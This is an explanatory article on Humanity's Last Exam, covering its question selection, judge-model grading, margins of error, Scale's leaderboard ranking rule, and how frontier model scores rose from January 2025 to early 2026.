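# Frontier model scores on Humanity's Last Exam, January 2025 to March 2026

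## The exam, its grading and the single-digit scores of January 2025

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions for testing large language models. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research group, and Scale AI, a company that sells training data and testing services to AI developers, released it in January 2025. Every question has a short answer that a computer can check against a reference answer. A model's score is the percentage of questions it answers correctly. Every model in the first round of tests scored below 10%.

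The fullest account of the test is *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), which the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and a consortium made up mostly of the question writers published in *Nature*. They made a new exam because the old ones had become too easy. The leading models had passed 90% on MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a multiple-choice test from 2021 covering 57 subjects. Once every strong model scores in the nineties, the test is no longer useful for comparing them, because the few points that separate them can come from faulty questions as easily as from differences in ability. The organisers said that a high score on the harder exam would show expert-level performance on closed questions with checkable answers, but would not show that a model could do research by itself.

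Mathematics makes up 41% of the questions, biology and medicine 11%, computer science and AI 10%, physics 9%, humanities and social science 9%, chemistry 7%, engineering 4% and "other" 9%. These groups cover more than a hundred subjects, including chess, classical ballet, musicology and the pronunciation of Biblical Hebrew. Because of this weighting, a model that improves by ten points in mathematics alone gains 4.1 points overall, while the same improvement in chemistry adds 0.7.

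About 24% of the questions are multiple-choice, with five or more options. The rest require an exact answer, such as a number, a formula or a name. Around 14% of the questions require understanding an image. The other 2,158 form the text-only subset, and models that cannot process images are tested only on that subset.

One published sample question asks how many paired tendons are supported by a small oval bone found on each side of a hummingbird's tail. The answer is a number, so it is easy to grade, but finding it takes a specialist in bird anatomy or a lot of reading. A computer science sample defines a random process that moves around a network of points and lines, lists five classes of network, and asks for which class the process always settles into an even distribution. The question supplies all the information a solver needs, but working through it takes mathematical training. HLE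 includes both kinds of question, so a model can gain points by knowing more obscure facts or by reasoning better, and the total score alone does not distinguish the two.

### How the organisers chose the questions

Nearly 1,000 people from more than 500 institutions in 50 countries contributed questions, most of them professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees. The organisers offered $500,000 in prizes: $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper, which was probably the stronger incentive for many academics.

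A submission had to contain the question, the answer, a full written solution, the subject, and the contributor's name and affiliation. The submitted answers make up the answer key. Questions had to be original and have a single clear answer that a simple web search would not find. The rules excluded open-ended questions, matters of opinion and anything related to weapons of mass destruction.

The submission platform tested each question on existing models before it could go to human reviewers. It used GPT-4o and o1 from OpenAI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic and Gemini 1.5 Pro from Google. For questions without an image, it added two text-only OpenAI models, o1-mini and o1-preview. An exact-answer question went forward only if every model got it wrong. For multiple-choice questions, the organisers allowed one model to be right, since a model could pick the correct answer from five options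 by luck.

The platform logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed screening. The Decoder's *Frontier models fail hard at Humanity's Last Exam*, a news report on the release, puts the starting number at 70,000 questions, which is probably too high. The *Nature* paper counts attempts, and a single question could presumably produce several, because the organisers encouraged contributors to alter a question, for example by adding answer choices, when a model had reached the right answer by faulty reasoning.

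Questions that defeated the models then went through two rounds of human review, because a question can also defeat a model by being confusing or wrong. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), the preprint that first described the test, reproduces the reviewers' instructions. In the first round, reviewers with graduate degrees in the relevant field scored each question from 0 (discard) to 5 ("top-notch") and sent comments to its writer. Each question received one to three such reviews. Reviewers were to give a 0 to questions about what is ethical, and to requests for a proof or an explanation, since no automatic grader could mark a proof or an explanation. They could accept a handful of items on film, television or riddles if these were hard enough.

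For the second round, the organisers picked the most thorough reviewers from the first and selected the final questions with them. The questions they were to mark down included those that were hard only because they required a long calculation or running code, since the models under test had no calculator and could not run code. All the scores from January 2025 are therefore tool-free, as the models had no web search either.

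According to the instructions, each review would take an estimated three to five minutes, and reviewers did not have to confirm an answer if doing so would take longer than five. They checked that questions were clear, suitably difficult and within the rules, but relied largely on the question writers for correct answers. There may have been little alternative with questions this specialised, but it left room for mistakes in the answer key.

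About 6,000 candidate questions passed the first round. From these, the organisers drew a public set, which anyone can download, and a private set. The private set is a check on overfitting, where a model learns a test's particular questions rather than the skills behind them. A model trained on the public questions, by accident or on purpose, should do noticeably better on them than on private questions of the same difficulty.

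### From prompt to score

Before each question, every model receives the same instruction to give an explanation, an answer, and its confidence in that answer, from 0% to 100%. The explanation earns no marks, so a model that reasons badly but reaches the right answer scores the same as one that solves the problem properly.

The reply then goes to a judge model, a second language model whose only task is to decide whether the answer matches the key. In the official evaluation this is o3-mini, a small OpenAI model. A plain comparison of text would be too crude for the job, as an example printed by Phan and colleagues makes clear. The key to one question is the formula

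cos(π/n) / (2(1 + cos(π/n)))

and the model's answer is

cot(π/n) / (2 cot(π/2n)).

The two formulas are equal, although they share almost no symbols. cot(π/n) equals cos(π/n) / sin(π/n), and by a half-angle identity cot(π/2n) equals (1 + cos(π/n)) / sin(π/n). When both are substituted into the model's answer, the sines cancel, leaving the formula in the key. At n = 3, for example, both formulas equal 1/6. The judge model works through this simplification and marks the answer correct.

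The judge model fills in four fields for each reply. It first extracts the final answer, or writes "None" if the reply contains no definite one. It then explains why that answer does or does not match the correct one, and gives a verdict of "yes" or "no". Finally, it records the confidence that the tested model stated, or 100 if the reply did not include any. Its instructions allow a small margin of error on numerical questions and require a "no" for any other ambiguity or inconsistency.

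The judge model, o3-mini, is also instructed not to solve the problem or argue for any answer other than the one in the key. This keeps the grading uniform, since o3-mini would itself get most of the questions wrong. But when the key is wrong, a model that answers correctly gets no credit.

Accuracy is the number of "yes" verdicts divided by the number of questions, with no partial credit. On the full set of 2,500 questions, each correct answer adds 0.04 percentage points to the score.

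When scores are this low, even a very accurate judge model can distort them. If the judge wrongly passes one in every hundred incorrect answers, a model with a true accuracy of 2.7% would gain almost a full percentage point, more than a third of its true score, because it answers 97.3% of the questions incorrectly. A model with a true accuracy of 50% would gain only half a point, a hundredth of its true score.

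### The margin of error

The *Nature* paper gives a margin of error for each accuracy, for example 8.0 ± 1.1. These margins agree with the standard 95% margin for a proportion.

Give each question a score of 1 if the model's answer is correct and 0 if it is not, and let p be the probability of a correct answer on a question of this kind. The average score per question is then p. Because 1 squared is 1 and 0 squared is 0, the average of the squared score is p as well. The variance, which measures how far results spread around their average, is the average of the square minus the square of the average: p − p², or p(1 − p). If the questions are independent of one another their variances add, so the total over n questions has variance n × p(1 − p). Accuracy is that total divided by n. Dividing a quantity by n divides its variance by n², which leaves p(1 − p)/n, and the square root of this is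 the standard error, the typical size of the chance deviation in a score. Over thousands of questions, chance deviations follow a bell curve closely, and 95% of a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard errors of the centre. Hence:

margin = 1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

A model that answers 633 of 2,500 questions correctly has an accuracy of 25.32%. The standard error is √(0.2532 × 0.7468 / 2,500), or 0.0087, and multiplying it by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of error of 1.70 percentage points. This matches the 25.3 ± 1.7 given in *Nature* for GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025.

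DeepSeek-R1, which cannot process images, has a listed score of 8.5 ± 1.2. The formula gives that margin with n = 2,158, the size of the text-only subset. With n = 2,500, the margin would round to 1.1. DeepSeek-R1 therefore took a shorter exam than the other models, which makes its score slightly less certain.

The margin accounts for chance in which questions were included in the exam and in how the model answered on a given run, but not for wrong reference answers or mistakes by the judge model. The margin on the difference between two independent scores is the square root of the sum of their squared margins, so models at 4.1 ± 0.8 and 4.6 ± 0.8 would have to be about 1.1 points apart before chance became an unlikely explanation. This threshold is somewhat too strict when both models answered the same questions and tended to miss the same ones, but it works as a rule of thumb.

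### The first scores

Five models form the baseline for all later scores. The right-hand column below gives the final figures from *Nature*. The other two columns come from earlier versions of the preprint, when the public set was larger.

| Model | Accuracy on 3,000 questions (%) | Accuracy on 2,700 questions (%) | Accuracy on 2,500 questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.3 | 3.1 | 2.7 ± 0.6 |
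| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.3 | 4.8 | 4.1 ± 0.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 ± 0.8 |
| o1 | 9.1 | 8.8 | 8.0 ± 1.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (text-only questions) | 9.4 | 8.6 | 8.5 ± 1.2 |

On the final set, GPT-4o answered about 68 questions correctly and o1 about 200. The top two models, o1 and DeepSeek-R1, are reasoning models, trained to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. The 3.4-point gap between o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro is much larger than chance would explain. The half-point gaps between Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and between DeepSeek-R1 and o1, could be due to chance.

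At scores this low, breaking the results down by subject adds very little. On the full set, o1 scored highest in biology and medicine, with 10.4%, and lowest in engineering, with 6.3%. But engineering has only about 100 questions, which gives a margin of error of nearly five points, and biology and medicine has about 275, which gives one of 3.6, so the four-point difference could easily be due to chance.

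Four of the five models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and o1, had been used to select the questions, and the organisers had removed nearly everything those models could answer. If each model always gave the same reply to the same question, and if all the questions required exact answers, these four would have scored zero however capable they were. Their low scores therefore do not measure how often such models could answer expert questions in general. To measure that, the organisers would have had to keep the questions that the models got right.

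Even so, none of the panel models scored zero. One reason is that language models do not answer consistently. Suppose a model has a one-in-ten chance of answering each of 1,000 questions correctly. The check removes the 100 or so that it gets right on the first try. The model still has a one-in-ten chance on each of the remaining 900, so it will get about 90 of them right on a second try. Phan and colleagues set the models' temperature, a parameter that controls the randomness of the output, to zero wherever they could, but o1 ran only at 1.0. Even at zero, replies can vary somewhat between runs.

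Multiple-choice questions account for some more of the correct answers. The check allowed one panel model to be right on each of them, so the exam could include questions a model had already answered correctly. Guessing also helps. With 600 multiple-choice questions and five options each, a program picking at random would get 120 right and score 4.8% on the full set, even if it failed everything else. (The true figure is a little lower, because some questions have more than five options.) GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro all scored below 4.8%, because the check had kept the questions on which they chose a wrong option, and they often chose it again in the exam.

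Editing after the check may also have contributed. Reviewers were instructed to fix the mathematical typesetting of questions and to convert images to text where possible. According to the instructions, models often get a question right after such changes. A question could therefore have stumped the panel in its original form and become easier before it reached the exam. Nobody has quantified this effect, and it may be small.

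The organisers could have removed more of these questions by running the models repeatedly and discarding any question that any of them ever got right, but they chose to leave them in as a natural part of the set. In the *Nature* paper they warn that the true floor for current models is an open question and that small movements near zero are not strong evidence of progress. This warning applies especially to comparisons between models that were on the panel and models that were not. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, too late for it to take part, so the questions had not been screened against it. R1 scored 8.5% on the text-only subset, compared with 7.8% for o1. That lead is within the margin of error, and o1 was also at a disadvantage because the questions had been screened against it.

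The same reservation applies to the first increase in scores. OpenAI's o3-mini, which came out at the end of January 2025 and later served as the judge model, scored 13.4% on the text-only subset at its highest reasoning setting, against 7.8% for o1. That gap is far too large to be chance. Some of it must be a real improvement, and the results by subject support this: o3-mini reached 18.6% in mathematics and 15.3% in physics, but only 5.2% in the humanities, where it did worse than o1. If o3-mini had gained only because it wasn't on the panel, its scores would probably have risen more evenly across subjects. Still, some of the 5.6-point gap probably exists because o1 had been on the panel and o3-mini had not, and the scores don't show how much. A distortion of a few points mattered less as later models reached 20% and higher.

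### Why the early figures differ

Reports from January 2025 give scores of 3.3% for GPT-4o and 9.1% for o1, while the *Nature* table gives 2.7% and 8.0%. Each pair is correct for the version of the exam used at the time. Phan and colleagues announced HLE on Scale's website on 23 January 2025 with 3,000 public questions, and The Decoder took its figures from that version. The organisers then asked the public to report errors and removed questions whose answers were easy to find by web search. The public set shrank to 2,700 questions and, by April 2025, to the 2,500 that have been the standard exam since.

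All five models scored lower on the final set of 2,500 questions than on the original 3,000, which suggests that the removed questions were easier for them than those that stayed. A rough calculation supports this. On the original set, o1 answered about 273 questions correctly (9.1%), and on the final set it answered 200 (8.0%). If the only change had been the removal of 500 questions, o1 would have answered 73 of those correctly, or nearly 15%. The same calculation for GPT-4o gives about 6%, roughly double its overall accuracy.

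The judge model did change, however, from GPT-4o in the first version of the preprint to o3-mini in the *Nature* evaluation. A slightly stricter judge could account for much of a drop from 3.3% to 2.7%, even with the same questions. The scores also did not fall steadily. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 4.3% to 4.8% when the set shrank from 3,000 to 2,700 questions, because its number of correct answers stayed at about 129. The published figures do not show how much of each shift came from the questions, the judge model or ordinary variation between runs.

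The news site The Decoder lists "Gemini" at 6.2%, although Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 5.0% in the first version. The 6.2% figure appears to belong to Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, an experimental Google reasoning model that the organisers tested at the same time. That model scored 7.2% on the 2,700-question set.

The scores of the five models in the table differ by at most 1.1 points between versions. That is a large fraction of a score of 3% or 8%, so the choice of starting figure noticeably changes the multiple by which accuracy has grown since January 2025. The rise in percentage points is about the same with either version.

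## Scale's multimodal and text-only leaderboards, and the figures quoted in January 2026

After the launch, Scale AI recorded HLE scores on two leaderboards. The main board covers models that accept images and uses the full set of questions. The text-only board uses only questions that need no image. During 2025, the best score on the main board rose from 18.81% in the spring to 25.32% in August, while the best on the text-only board fell from 18.57% to 15.48%. The text-only score fell because the later rankings left out models that accept images, which included the strongest ones.

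### What each board measures

The main board admits only multimodal models, which take in images as well as text, according to Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam (Preview)*, the archived board for the 2,700-question version of the exam. A text-only model that answered 20% of the text questions correctly and missed every question with an image would score only 17.3% on the full set. Scale therefore runs a separate board for text-only models.

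For its main board, Scale tests each model on all the public questions under the official procedure, with o3-mini as the judge. It reports no results on the private set, so readers can't use the board to check for overfitting.

Scale evidently tested Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on the text-only subset but listed it on the main board. Its score there is 24.37 ± 1.81. On the main board's 2,500 questions, every score is a multiple of 0.04, and 24.37 is not. The score does match 526 correct answers out of 2,158, the number of questions in the text-only subset, and the margin fits that number too.

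Neither board lets models use tools. Partly for this reason, the video-call company Zoom set up its *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* for systems that can search the web or run code. Many of the highest scores that developers announce come from such systems, or from modes that use far more computation on each question, and Scale's boards leave them out. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026) gave 48.4% as the record on 12 February 2026, for Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. Linh and Nga (2026), in *Vietnamese engineer co-leads Nature paper introducing Humanity's Last Exam for AI*, reported 48.1% for Zoom's own system and between 38.6% and 50.7% for Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI. In November 2026, Scale's main board still had no row with any of these scores.

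### How Scale ranks the models

Under Scale AI's published rule, a model's rank is one plus the number of models significantly better than it. One model counts as significantly better than another if the lower end of its 95% margin lies above the upper end of the other's. Models with the same number of significantly better models above them share a rank, even if their scores differ.

The top of the main board on 7 August 2025 works out as follows.

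| Accuracy (%) | Lower end | Upper end | Significantly better models | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25.32 ± 1.70 | 23.62 | 27.02 | 0 | 1 |
| 21.64 ± 1.61 | 20.03 | 23.25 | 1 | 2 |
| 20.32 ± 1.58 | 18.74 | 21.90 | 1 | 2 |
| 19.20 ± 1.54 | 17.66 | 20.74 | 1 | 2 |
| 18.16 ± 1.51 | 16.65 | 19.67 | 2 | 3 |
| 18.08 ± 1.51 | 16.57 | 19.59 | 2 | 3 |
| 17.80 ± 1.50 | 16.30 | 19.30 | 2 | 3 |
| 14.28 ± 1.37 | 12.91 | 15.65 | 7 | 8 |

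The model at 19.20 has an upper end of 20.74. Only the leader has a lower end above that (23.62), so the model ranks second, tied with the models at 21.64 and 20.32. The model at 18.16 has an upper end of 19.67. The leader and the model at 21.64 both have lower ends above that, so it ranks third, even though four models have higher scores. The model at 14.28 is significantly worse than all seven models above it, so it ranks eighth.

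A model ranked third on Humanity's Last Exam can therefore be fifth, sixth or seventh by score. A developer can also truthfully say that its model shares second place when two other models scored up to 2.4 points higher.

The rule is stricter than an ordinary test of the difference between two scores, because the margins don't overlap only if the scores differ by more than the sum of the margins. For the models at 21.64 and 19.20, that sum is 1.61 + 1.54, or 3.15 points. The margin on the difference between two independent scores is smaller, √(1.61² + 1.54²), or 2.23 points. The two models differ by 2.44 points, so the first would rank ahead under an ordinary test, but they tie under Scale's rule. The rule rarely credits a model with a lead that is due to chance, but it misses some real leads.

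The ranking method can also give different ranks to models with nearly equal scores. On the archived preview board, a model with 7.22% ranks second and one with 7.07% ranks third, a difference of four questions out of 2,700. The lower-scoring model ranks third because the upper end of its margin, 8.04%, is just below another model's lower end of 8.06%.

The board is also maintained by hand and occasionally contains errors. In August 2025 one row read 7.24 ± 76.00, evidently because someone had entered the calibration error, also 76, as the margin. That row was gone by November 2026. The November board numbers its 55 rows from 1 to 55 in order of score, although the page still gives the older ranking rule, under which the five models behind the leader, with scores from 44.32 to 46.50, would share second place.

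### The leading scores up to February 2026

Wikipedia's article on the exam has carried dated tables of results from Scale's leaderboards, listing the best model from each developer. In the table of 15 August 2025, GPT-5 led with 25.32, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro (5 June version) with 21.64. In the table of 18 February 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 45.90.

| Date | Board | Leading model | Accuracy (%) |
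|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | Main, preview version | Probably an early Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18.81 ± 1.47 |
| 1 April 2025 | Text-only, preview version | Probably an early Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18.57 ± 1.57 |
| 5 August 2025 | Text-only | Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507 | 15.43 |
| August 2025 | Main | GPT-5 | 25.32 ± 1.70 |
| 30 August 2025 | Text-only | gpt-oss-120b | 15.48 |
| January 2026 | Main | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 37.52 ± 1.90 |
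| 18 February 2026 | Main | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.90 |

The identities of the first two leaders are inferred from the facts that their scores are almost the same, that no other model came close to either, and that Google had released the first version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in the last week of March. The January 2026 row also has to be worked out, as explained below alongside the figures that newspapers quoted that month.

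The top score on the main board rose about 27 points in less than a year. The comparison is not exact, because the earliest score comes from the 2,700-question version. When Scale AI moved to the final set on 3 April 2025, it replaced some deleted questions with others from a reserve pool, and it said in its update note that existing models scored similarly on both versions. The later increases, from 25.32 to 37.52 and then to 45.90, are each several times larger than the margin of error on the difference.

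The table's dates show when a score was on the leaderboard, which can be well after the model's release. Google released Gemini 3 Pro in mid-November 2025, about three months before Gemini 3.1 Pro, although the table's dates for the two models are only a few weeks apart.

By November 2026 the 45.90 row was no longer on the board. The simplest explanation is that Scale retested the model. Like Kimi K2.5's 24.37, 45.90 is not a multiple of 0.04, so the original run cannot have covered exactly 2,500 questions. The score would fit 1,147 correct answers out of 2,499, which could mean one reply was missing. The November board has a row at 46.44, which equals 1,161 out of 2,500 and could be the same model after a complete run. The half-point difference would not change any conclusion about Gemini 3.1 Pro.

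The lower part of the February table is a poor guide to how developers compared at the time. The scores for Mistral Medium 3 (4.52%) and Amazon's Nova Pro (4.40%) were already in the August 2025 table. Scale had since tested newer models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Moonshot AI, but the best results for Mistral and Amazon were still the old ones. Using the table to rank companies would therefore mean comparing models from early 2026 with models at least half a year older.

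### Why the text-only leader fell

The April 2025 ranking in Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Text Only)* (2025) includes both text-only and multimodal models. DeepSeek-R1, which cannot process images, is tied for fourth place at 8.57%. Llama 3.2 90B Vision Instruct and Qwen2-VL-72B-Instruct, both built to read images, rank lower, as do Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Flash. At that point the leaderboard compared all models on the same text questions, whether or not they could process images.

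By August the text-only table listed only models without image input. Qwen3-235B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, led on 5 August with 15.43%, ahead of an updated DeepSeek-R1 with 14.04% and o3-mini with 13.37%. By 30 August gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI had released for anyone to download, led with 15.48%. It had answered one more question correctly than Qwen3-235B, 334 against 333 out of 2,158.

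GPT-5 scored 25.32% on the full set in the same month. It would probably have led the text-only board by a wide margin, since the text-only questions make up 86% of the full set, but it was not listed there because it accepts images. Nearly all the leading models did by then, so the text-only board compared a smaller group, mostly models with downloadable weights, and its top score no longer measured the best that any model could do on text.

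The questions had also changed. The margins of error on the April board fit a test of about 2,350 questions, the size of the text-only part of the 2,700-question version. The later scores use the 2,158 text-only questions in the final set. This change may have lowered the later scores slightly, because the baseline models scored slightly lower on the final set than on the first version. It cannot account for much of the drop, because Scale AI found that models scored about the same on the final set as on the version before it.

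### Three different "highest scores" in one week

*Nature* published the HLE paper online on 28 January 2026, and news reports that week gave different figures for the highest score. Byford, in *AIs fail 'Humanity’s Last Exam' on the cutting edge of human knowledge*, a summary for journalists from the Australian Science Media Centre, reported GPT-5's 25.3% as the highest. Riemer and Peter (2026), in *AI is failing ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’*, ranked Gemini 3 Pro Preview first with 38.3%, followed by GPT-5 with 25.3% and Grok 4 with 24.5%. A few days later, Linh and Nga reported a range of 37.5% to 38.3% for Gemini 3 Pro.

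Byford's figure is correct for the paper. Below the five baseline models, the results table in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* has a separate block for three post-release models:

| Post-release model | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 7.8 ± 1.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.6 ± 1.6 |
| GPT-5 | 25.3 ± 1.7 |

The organisers separate these models because their developers had access to the questions before releasing the models. Access did not guarantee a high score, as Claude 4 Sonnet did no better than o1, which came out before the exam.

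The table stops at GPT-5 because of the journal's schedule. *Nature* accepted the paper on 25 November 2025. According to the trade magazine R&D World, Google released Gemini 3 Pro in the middle of that month, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November, and OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December. The organisers probably last updated the table in August or soon after, because its seven models that accept images all match rows on Scale's main board of 7 August 2025, in both accuracy and calibration error (the typical gap between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right). GPT-5, for example, has 25.3 and 50 in the paper and 25.32 and 50 on the board. When the paper came out, its top score was more than five months old and about 13 points behind the leader.

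A note under the table refers readers to lastexam.ai, the exam's own website, for newer results. The 38.3% almost certainly comes from that site. Riemer and Peter are not quoting Scale's list, since Scale's main board has no row at 38.3% or at 24.5%, the score they give for Grok 4.

Scale's board has a row at 37.52 ± 1.90, which is very probably the same Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Linh and Nga credit their figures to the leaderboards of Scale and of Artificial Analysis, a US company that tests AI models independently. The lower end of their range, 37.5%, matches the 37.52 row, and the neighbouring rows, at 36.24 and 40.56, are too far away to be mistaken for it. Google's own figure for the model was also 37.5%. The 0.8 points between 37.52 and 38.3 equal about 20 questions out of 2,500. Two runs of one model could easily differ by that much, since the margin on the difference is 2.7 points.

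A figure of 29.9% for a GPT model also circulated around the time of publication, but it is harder to attribute. The model cannot be GPT-5, which has 25.3% in the paper, on Scale's board and in the list that Riemer and Peter quote. A GPT model with 29.9% would have ranked second in that list, so the figure either came from a slightly different version of the table or was added later. The model is most likely GPT-5.2, OpenAI's newest at the time, though GPT-5 Pro is also possible.

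One row on Scale's board, at 27.80 ± 1.76, could be the same model as the 29.9% figure. If the 29.9% comes from a run on the full set, its own margin is about 1.8 points and the margin on the difference is 2.5, which is larger than the 2.1-point gap. But a row at 30.12 and GPT-5 Pro's 31.64 are also within that margin, so a score near 29.9 is very weak evidence of a match.

The Wikipedia table of February 2026 is slightly better evidence. It lists GPT-5 Pro as OpenAI's best model on Scale's board, and GPT-5.2 had been available for two months by then. If Scale had already tested GPT-5.2, it must have scored no more than GPT-5 Pro's 31.64%, and 27.80% would fit. This still doesn't prove that 27.80% was GPT-5.2's score. The list of leading scores is the same either way, because neither 27.80% nor 29.9% was ever in first place.

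### Why one model gets several scores

The figures for Gemini 3 Pro from Google, Scale and lastexam.ai lie within a point of one another, but the figures for GPT-5.2 vary more. R&D World lists OpenAI's own results as 34.5% for GPT-5.2 Thinking and 36.6% for GPT-5.2 Pro, a more expensive version. *GPT-5.2 Is Frontier Only For The Frontier*, a roundup of reactions to the model's release, quotes 31.4% from Artificial Analysis. Linh and Nga give about 35.4%. If Scale's 27.80 row is also for GPT-5.2, the lowest and highest figures for the standard model are more than seven points apart, a larger gap than the whole rise on the main board from spring to August 2025.

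The reasoning setting probably explains much of this. Developers let users choose how much a model reasons before it answers, through settings such as "high", "xhigh" and "max". The 31.4% is for GPT-5.2 on "high". Linh and Nga credit two leaderboards, and the 35.4% presumably comes from Artificial Analysis, since Scale's has no matching figure. Artificial Analysis would then have two results four points apart for the same model, with the same questions and grading method, and a higher reasoning setting is the most likely cause.

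The setting matters much less near the top of the range. In Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard* for August 2026, Claude Opus 5 scores 54.9% on "max" and 54.4% on "xhigh", a gap well within what chance could produce. A score is hard to interpret without its setting, particularly when a developer reports its model at the highest setting and an outside evaluator uses a lower one to save money.

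The evaluators also use different questions. Scale's main board uses all 2,500, while Artificial Analysis uses only the 2,158 without images, so that it can compare every model on the same test. The full-set score is a weighted average of the two parts:

full-set accuracy = 0.863 × accuracy on text questions + 0.137 × accuracy on image questions

Suppose a model answers 35% of the text questions correctly and 25% of the image questions. Artificial Analysis would report 35.0%, and Scale would report 33.6%, a difference of 1.4 points. For the difference to reach seven points, the model would have to score about 50 points lower on images than on text, which is impossible if it scores 35% on text. The choice of questions affects the scores, but it can't explain the largest differences.

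Grading also adds small differences between scores. Scale uses o3-mini as the judge model, while Artificial Analysis uses its own language model to check whether two answers are equal, with a small tolerance for numbers. The two will sometimes disagree, for instance over whether 3.1 is close enough to 3.14. Scale AI acknowledges that the choice of judge and prompt can slightly change results in such borderline cases, and encourages other evaluators to document their judges and prompts. If two judges disagreed on one reply in a hundred, the score could shift by at most one percentage point, and by less if some disagreements cancelled out.

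The prompt is the hardest of these factors to measure. Scale's system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the question, asks for an explanation, an answer and a level of confidence. For models that don't accept a system prompt, Scale puts the instruction in the question itself. Another evaluator might ask only for the answer. The effect is probably small for reasoning models, since they work through the problem before answering anyway, but nobody has published a comparison on HLE that isolates it.

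Some evaluators test a combination of models. Artificial Analysis labels one of its entries "Claude Fable 5" with an "Opus 4.8 Fallback". Anthropic's safeguards pass certain requests from Fable 5 to another model, so part of the score may come from Claude Opus 4.8. HLE includes many biology and chemistry questions, where safeguards are likely to be triggered more often than in subjects such as classics.

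OpenAI reported higher scores for GPT-5.2 than outside testers did, but Google's figures do not show the same pattern. There's An AI For That, a directory of AI products that also collects test results, lists Google's own score for Gemini 3.1 Pro as 44.4%, which is 1.5 points below Scale's 45.90. Both this difference and the one between Google's and Scale's scores for Gemini 3 Pro are within the margin of error.

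Sites that collect scores from many developers can add to the confusion, because they often put results from different test conditions in one column. For Muse Spark, a model that Meta released in April 2026, the same directory lists 42.8%, while the tracking site LLM Stats lists 58.4%. The higher figure almost certainly comes from a run with tools, many parallel attempts or both, because differences in the judge model or the image questions could not account for a gap of nearly 16 points. Similarly, Grok 4 has 24.5% in the list from January 2026 and up to 50.7% in xAI's announcements.

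Comparisons over time are safest when they use one evaluator and one set of conditions. For tool-free scores on the full set, Scale's main board is the best choice because it has kept the same final questions and the same judge since April 2025. Evaluators often differ by two or three points, so gaps of that size mean little. The rise from 25.32% to 45.90% on Scale's board is far larger, so it does not depend on the choice of evaluator.

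### Scores since March 2026

Scores have continued to rise. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic made available to selected organisations in April 2026, reached 64.7% with tools, the highest of 74 models on LLM Stats that spring. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 led Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark* with 61.4%. The top score on Scale's main board in November was 54.80 ± 1.94, more than eight points ahead of second place. By then evaluators had begun to adopt HLE-Diamond, a smaller selection of the exam's questions. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now uses it and classes the original exam as a legacy test, and Scale Labs' *Leaderboards* page also has a Diamond board.

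## Longer reasoning without tools

Tool-free scores, with one attempt per question, rose from 8.0% for o1 to 44.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro (as reported by Google) in little more than a year. Much of that rise came from longer reasoning. When OpenAI ran one model at three reasoning settings, its HLE score at the highest setting was nearly three times its score at the lowest. But newer models also contain more factual knowledge, and for the highest-scoring models the published data don't separate the two causes.

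### How developers train a reasoning model

A language model learns most of what it knows in pretraining, by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) across trillions of tokens. To make a reasoning model, developers then add reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as competition mathematics or programming tasks with tests. The model attempts a problem, a program checks the final answer, and training makes the steps that led to correct answers more likely.

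DeepSeek has published its method for R1, which works on groups of attempts at the same problem. Each attempt receives a reward, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and then a weight:

weight of an attempt = its reward − the average reward of the group

Suppose the model writes eight solutions and two are correct. The average reward is 0.25, so each correct solution has a weight of +0.75 and each wrong one has −0.25. Training raises the probability of the tokens in the two correct solutions and lowers it for those in the other six. (DeepSeek also divides the weights by the spread of the rewards, which changes the size of the adjustments but not their direction.) If all eight are wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Reinforcement learning therefore mostly strengthens methods that already work some of the time, and it is a poor way to teach a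 model a fact that was absent from its pretraining data.

The basic reward does not depend on length, but the chains of steps grow longer during training because attempts that check a result or try a second approach succeed more often, and training makes those habits more common. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes this kind of training for two models that anyone can download. It used problems from coding, mathematics, science and other fields, with techniques similar to those behind o3.

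HLE suits models trained this way because the judge model grades only the final answer, much as the reward in training depends only on the final answer, and because 41% of the questions are mathematical. A mathematics question usually contains everything needed to solve it, so a longer and more careful derivation can turn a wrong answer into a right one. Longer reasoning helps much less with a question about the tendons of a hummingbird's tail if the model hasn't already learned the anatomy.

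### The developers' scores in order

The first two scores below come from the exam's organisers, and the rest are the developers' own.

| Date of release | Model | Tool-free accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o1 | 8.0 |
| January 2025 | o3-mini (text-only subset) | 13.4 |
| March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, first version | 18.8 |
| April 2025 | o3 | 20.2 |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 | 25.4 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 24.8 |
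| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 37.5 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.0 |
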